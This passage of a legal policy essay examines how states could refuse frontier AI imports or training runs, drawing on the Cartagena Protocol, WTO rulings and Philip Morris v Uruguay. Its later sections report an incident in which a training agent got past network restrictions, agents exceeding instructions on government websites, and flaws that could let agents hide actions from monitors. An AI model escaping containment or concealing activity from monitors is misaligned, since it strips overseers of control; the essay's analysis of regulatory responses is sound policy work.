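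**Prior assessment.** The clause could omit this requirement, as Article 11(4) in effect does for grain, and decisions would be faster. But the bans in *EC–Biotech* and Mexico's decree failed for lack of a proper assessment. Although those rulings came under rules that do not cover AI, a government defending "necessity" under GATS will need much the same evidence. The compromise is to require an assessment for the refusal but not for the waiting period. The assessment can be a few pages that draw on the developer's tests and another authority's work. It should not depend on source code, because of the digital clauses, and an assessor will usually learn more from remote access anyway.

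A refusal under the AI clause would expire after six months unless the office wrote a new assessment. The Protocol lets a refusal stand indefinitely, which would be unreasonable for AI because new tests may resolve the doubt within weeks and the refused model may be obsolete within a year. Six months is a guess, though a defensible one. A small office may miss the date and let in a model it still fears, whereas under the Protocol silence does not count as consent. But automatic expiry makes the office bear the consequences of delay, which it can avoid by reassessing the model in time. A drafter who distrusts the office more than the companies could have the refusal turn into strict conditions after six months, instead of full consent.

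**Relation to trade treaties.** A national statute cannot release a state from its treaties, so a clause giving the statute priority over them would not excuse a breach. Paragraphs 4 and 5 instead include two requirements from GATS and the TBT Agreement, a search for less restrictive measures and equal treatment. If several states include the text in a treaty, they should not copy the Protocol's conflicting recitals. An operative article could state that, between the parties, a refusal meeting the conditions counts as a necessary measure under GATS Article XIV. The article would not bind other states, and after *Peru–Agricultural Products* a WTO panel might not follow it even between parties. A WTO waiver would be more secure but much harder to get.

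### Protectionism, lost benefits, weak offices and evasion

The AI industry fears disguised protectionism, as the seed exporters did. In its *Trade Principles for a Competitive Global AI Market* (2023), CCIA, an American technology association, calls for "binding and enforceable trade rules" against barriers to AI. The worry is reasonable. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* predicts that governments will respond to job losses from AI with import restrictions, among other measures, and a ministry under pressure over jobs could easily cite "lack of scientific certainty" to justify a restriction.

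The equal-treatment rule is the main protection, but it is weakest where it is needed most, because most countries have no domestic frontier model to compare with imports. In those countries, protection has to come from the duties to name a harm, publish reasons and lift the refusal when the evidence arrives. A trade panel will notice if a country refuses three foreign models just as its national champion launches one of similar ability.

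Refusing a frontier AI system would also deprive people of its benefits, an objection the Protocol never faced on this scale. OpenAI reported more than 159 million ChatGPT users in the EU at the end of March 2026, over a third of the population, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Becomes First AI Chatbot To Face Tougher EU Rules* (2026). Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT provides limited evidence of the loss. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

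A country loses far less by refusing one new model than such figures suggest, because people keep the older ones, much as Veranian farmers can still plant ordinary maize. It loses the difference between the newest model and the next best. That difference may be large in medicine or security, where the duty to choose the least restrictive measure is meant to preserve access.

A small office cannot evaluate a frontier model, and at the moment most large ones can't either. The Commission is still building secure environments for testing advanced models, etailment reports, though a scientific panel of 60 experts assists it, according to Arab48. Smaller states would have to pool their work or accept an assessment from a foreign institute. This is more acceptable for AI than for seed, because a model's risks don't depend on local ecology. The drawback is that the institutes with the best access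 are mostly in the countries that export the models. A state can reduce the burden by charging the applicant for outside tests, as Article 15 of the Protocol allows.

Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose in Italy after the ban. A user who wants a model's weights needs such a tool only long enough to download them. Arab48 notes that an open licence does not exempt the developer of a systemic-risk model from the AI Act. A regulator could therefore fine the developer, but a fine would not delete copies already downloaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

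The usefulness of such a clause depends on who would cause the harm. Banks, hospitals and grid operators buy through contracts, have auditors and obey the law, so a refusal will keep an unreliable model out of their systems. It barely affects a criminal who wants help with an intrusion. The clause is therefore worth having against accidents and unreliable behaviour in products and remotely accessed models, but it is close to useless once a model's weights have been published. A state that fears the release of a model's weights has to act beforehand, which normally means persuading the government of the country where the developer works.

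## Refusing frontier AI training on a country's own territory

To train a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months, producing a file that contains the model's weights. A government that wants to refuse training in a data centre on its own territory can act before the weights exist, without first persuading another government.

A clause about import decisions does not apply to a model trained inside the country, even if the chips and data come from abroad. The state does not need such a clause, because international law lets it forbid activities on its own territory unless it has agreed otherwise. Switzerland stopped its farmers from growing genetically modified crops without needing the Protocol's permission, and a parliament could stop large training runs in the same way.

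A government does need a domestic law to refuse training, and existing AI law mostly does not provide one. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, although a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. The model clause for imports can't be extended to training as written, because it depends partly on test results and nobody can test a model before it exists. A training law would have to base refusals on the planned amount of computing power, perhaps along with test results from the developer's previous model. The law should apply based on where the chips are, because the engineers controlling them are often in another country.

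An uncertainty clause would give the state a defence when it uses this power. In a domestic court, the state could rely on the clause if a company argued that the minister had no proof of harm. The clause would help less before an international tribunal, although it could show that investors knew about the rule when they arrived. It would have to be in a treaty to do more there.

### Promises to foreign service companies

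GATS covers foreign companies that set up locally as well as services sold from abroad. Renting out computing power is a service that many WTO members have opened to foreign companies. A developer that trains its own model in its own building has no customer yet, but GATS defines supply to include production, so the developer's home government could argue that training is the first stage of producing a chatbot service. No WTO panel has ruled on that argument.

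If GATS applies, a total ban on training could count as a zero quota, as the American betting laws did. A cap on computing power or electricity is easier to defend, because a footnote to Article XVI excludes limits on "inputs for the supply of services" from the article's rule against output quotas. The state would have to treat foreign and domestic developers alike, or justify the difference under the general exceptions. EU members must also respect EU rules on companies' freedom to establish themselves in other member states.

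### What Philip Morris lost in Uruguay

Investment treaties are a more expensive risk because the company itself can usually bring a claim for damages. These treaties, most of them between two countries, forbid expropriation without compensation and require "fair and equitable treatment", which rules out arbitrary measures.

The tobacco company Philip Morris used a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay to challenge two of Uruguay's health rules. One allowed only one variant of each cigarette brand, so that smokers would not think Marlboro Gold was safer than Marlboro Red. The other enlarged health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of the pack. The company wanted Uruguay to repeal the rules and pay about $25 million, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Sàrl v Uruguay*. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected the company's claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards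 Uruguay's costs.

The tribunal gave two reasons for finding no expropriation in *PM Uruguay Award*. First, the local business was still profitable, and a partial loss of profit is not expropriation "as long as sufficient value remains". Second, Uruguay had used its police powers, a state's ordinary authority to protect the public. Such measures do not require compensation if they are proportionate, non-discriminatory and taken in good faith. The tribunal cited earlier awards that upheld outright bans on a fuel additive in California and an insecticide in Canada.

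An operator barred from training frontier models in its data centre can still rent the site out for running existing ones, so the site will often keep much of its value. Uruguay's lawyers argued that a tribunal should look at the whole investment, and gave the similar example of an owner of 13 buildings who can no longer use seven of them because of asbestos. A company that built a site solely to train its own next model would lose more, and the host government would have to rely on police powers.

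The tribunal was also lenient about evidence. Philip Morris complained that Uruguay had no scientific proof that its rules would work. The tribunal replied that Uruguay, with its limited resources, could rely on the evidence behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention without doing its own studies. No other country had a single-variant rule. Uruguay had not researched the rule's effects in detail, few records of the discussions existed, and the tribunal described the rule as something like a "bright idea". It still found the rule reasonable when it was adopted and saw no need to decide whether it had worked. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016), the arbitrator Gary Born disagreed about this rule but agreed with almost all of the tribunal's other conclusions.

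The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* was much more lenient than the WTO was with Japan's apple rules, where a general discussion of the disease was not enough. It accepted that requiring health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packs was in one sense arbitrary, since Uruguay could have chosen 75% or 85%, but said that "some limit had to be set". A government could defend a threshold for computing power in the same way.

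However, the evidence on AI is weaker than the evidence on tobacco. The tribunal stressed the "strong scientific consensus" that smoking kills. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018) doubts that tribunals would be as deferential where the science is less clear and no international framework like the tobacco convention exists. Both problems apply to frontier AI. Arbitrators also do not have to follow earlier awards.

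A treaty with an uncertainty clause could supply part of the missing framework. The tribunal used the tobacco convention as a "point of reference" for whether Uruguay had acted reasonably, even though Switzerland had not joined the convention. The *EC–Biotech* panel, by contrast, had declined to rely on the Protocol in a dispute with countries that were not parties to it. At least before investment arbitrators, then, a state that refused a training run could cite an AI treaty against an investor whose home country had not joined. The treaty would help show that the refusal was reasonable, but it would not excuse a refusal that broke a separate promise to the investor.

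### Contracts with data-centre operators

Governments often attract large projects with contracts on land, electricity and taxes. Some of these contracts contain a stabilisation clause, in which the state promises either to exempt the project from new laws or to compensate the investor for applying them. The tribunal in *Philip Morris* said that a state may change its general laws "at least in the absence of a stabilization clause". Some investment treaties contain an umbrella clause, which can turn a breach of contract into a breach of the treaty.

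A ministry can largely avoid this problem by writing the power to refuse training into the contract. The operator would agree that the authority may refuse or suspend runs above a threshold when it cannot establish that they are safe, and the contract would specify who bears the cost. The operator may ask for cheaper electricity in return, or go elsewhere.

The developer and the operator will usually have a contract with each other, which may excuse the operator if the state forbids the work. This does not protect the state, because each company may be a foreign investor with a separate claim against the state.

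### Before construction and during a run

| | Refusal before construction | Order to stop a running facility |
|---|---|---|
| What the company loses | Planning costs and hoped-for profits | Use of buildings and chips, and time on an unfinished model |
| Investment treaties | Often no protected investment yet | Protection applies |
| Contract with the state | Still open to negotiation | May already contain a stabilisation clause |
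| Evidence | Forecasts and tests of earlier models | Tests and records from the run itself |
| Effect on the risk | The developer may build elsewhere | Work stops at once, though possibly too late |

Refusing before construction is legally much safer. The Swiss treaty with Uruguay, for instance, lets each state refuse to admit investments for reasons of public security, order, health or morality. In *Mihaly v. Sri Lanka* (2002), a tribunal held that an American company's spending on a power plant that never went ahead was not a protected investment. But some treaties, including many American ones, protect companies against discrimination when they seek to enter.

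A government that stops a running facility may have to pay compensation. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a tribunal awarded a Spanish company about $5.5 million after Mexico refused to renew the licence for its hazardous waste landfill. The arbitrators found that Mexico had refused because of local political opposition, not a serious danger. Verania's officials had a similar problem, since they did not mention their worries about maize buyers. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over its early exit from nuclear power, in a settlement that also ended a treaty claim by the Swedish company Vattenfall.

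The uncertainty clause is most useful before construction, when the authority knows least. Once a training run is under way, the authority has better evidence, but stopping the run costs more. A short suspension should cost much less than a closure, because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one. The sensible arrangement is to approve construction on the condition that the developer gets separate consent for each very large run.

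### Whether a training run is contained use

The Protocol's closest parallel to training is contained use, which needs no advance informed agreement but must meet the importing country's standards. A host state could set such standards for training runs and demand a risk assessment for each one.

Article 3(b), in the text from the Centre for International Law, requires "specific measures that effectively limit" an organism's contact with, and impact on, the outside environment. The work must take place in a facility or other physical structure. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the negotiators argued about whether the barriers had to be physical or whether chemical and biological ones were enough. Article 3(b) leaves this to national law. Norway and Switzerland allow chemical or biological barriers only in combination with physical ones, while the Philippines requires a national committee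 to inspect and approve the facility.

For AI, a physical barrier would be a set of machines with no connection to the outside. Software filters and monitoring are more like a biological barrier, such as a mutation that stops a microbe from surviving outside the laboratory. They may work well, but their success depends on how the model behaves. Much of today's training involves practice with tools and search engines, so a rule like Norway's would require the developer to simulate them inside the closed system.

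The Protocol also covers organisms developed domestically. Article 16(3) requires governments to take appropriate measures against accidental spread across borders, such as requiring a risk assessment before an organism's first release. Article 16(4) asks them to try to ensure that every organism, "whether imported or locally developed", goes through a suitable period of observation before use. Neither provision contains an uncertainty clause, so a drafter who copied only the uncertainty clauses in Articles 10(6) and 11(8) would miss the parts of the treaty most relevant to training.

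A model's first release would be harder to identify. A company would probably choose the day it offers the model to customers. But employees may use it before then, and an agent in training can affect other people's computers as soon as it can reach them. The law should therefore require an assessment before the developer gives a model live access to outside systems, even during training.

### The September 2026 incident

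The argument that a training run is safe can depend on the barrier around the model. OpenAI disclosed that on 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run had got past restrictions on its network access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument for why the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt. It stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

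This was OpenAI's second training pause in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The newspaper connects the pause with other incidents from the summer, when the company's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of agents to test its defences, and that the agents found flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which is a narrower claim than that no route exists.

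Under the Protocol's definition, the September run was arguably not contained, because the measures did not effectively limit the agent's contact with the outside. OpenAI could answer that "limit" does not mean "eliminate", and that a laboratory still counts as contained if an insect gets out. That answer is reasonable for a single accident, but when an assumption behind the safety case turns out to be false, an authority should still suspend its approval until someone has checked the repair.

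On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported vulnerabilities they had found earlier in the year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An authority with powers over contained use could have required independent verification before training restarted, without having to prove that the agents would escape again. Requiring such checks is probably the best use for an uncertainty clause on training.

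### What a refusal cannot reach

A clause copied from the Protocol would cover only harm in the deciding state, but an agent that escapes from a data centre may well cause harm in another country. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents since July. A host state can forbid a training run on its territory because of harm abroad, so its clause should refer to harm "in this country or elsewhere". Customary international law supports this by requiring states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause significant harm to other states. No court has yet applied that duty to AI training.

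Article 17 of the Protocol is another useful precedent. A government that knows of an accidental release likely to cause serious harm must notify any states that may be affected and consult them about emergency measures. A training law could require developers to tell the authority at once if an AI model escapes, so that it can warn other governments.

A state cannot inspect or stop a training run abroad, although it can regulate the foreign activities of its own companies to some extent. A developer can also move its training to another country. New sites with enough electricity take years to build, but a company with spare capacity abroad can copy a half-trained model there and continue.

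For most governments, a law against frontier AI training would be a precaution against a project nobody has proposed. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted about 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025, and far fewer could host a frontier training run. In the same year, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China 15%. These figures are more than a year old and cover only known clusters, but the ranking seems unlikely to have changed.

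### Whether a few refusals could still matter

The same concentration of computing power is the best argument for taking refusals seriously. Two governments controlled about nine tenths of the computing power tracked by Epoch AI, so an agreement between them would have covered nearly all large-scale training. Sites large enough for such training are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. By comparison, a country that refuses modified maize leaves every other market open to the exporter.

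The United States and China have strong reasons not to refuse. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". American companies lead the field, and he thinks restraint would benefit China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, which makes a pause easier to imagine but commits neither government to one.

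Smaller hosts have some influence because developers are looking abroad for electricity and land. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building a campus near Abu Dhabi with American companies that is planned to reach five gigawatts. If several such countries refused, they could delay some projects and make others more expensive. They would have more influence if they adopted the same threshold and conditions, because a developer could not then use one country's looser terms to bargain with another.

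A state that refuses also gives up its chance to inspect the model. If the developer takes the run to a country with weaker rules, the world may be no safer, and the refusing state will know less about it than it would have as host. A small state is therefore usually better off allowing the run with strict containment, access for outside testers and a right to stop it. Outright refusal makes more sense if the developer has nowhere else to go, or if the danger is great enough that the state does not want to take part in the run at all.
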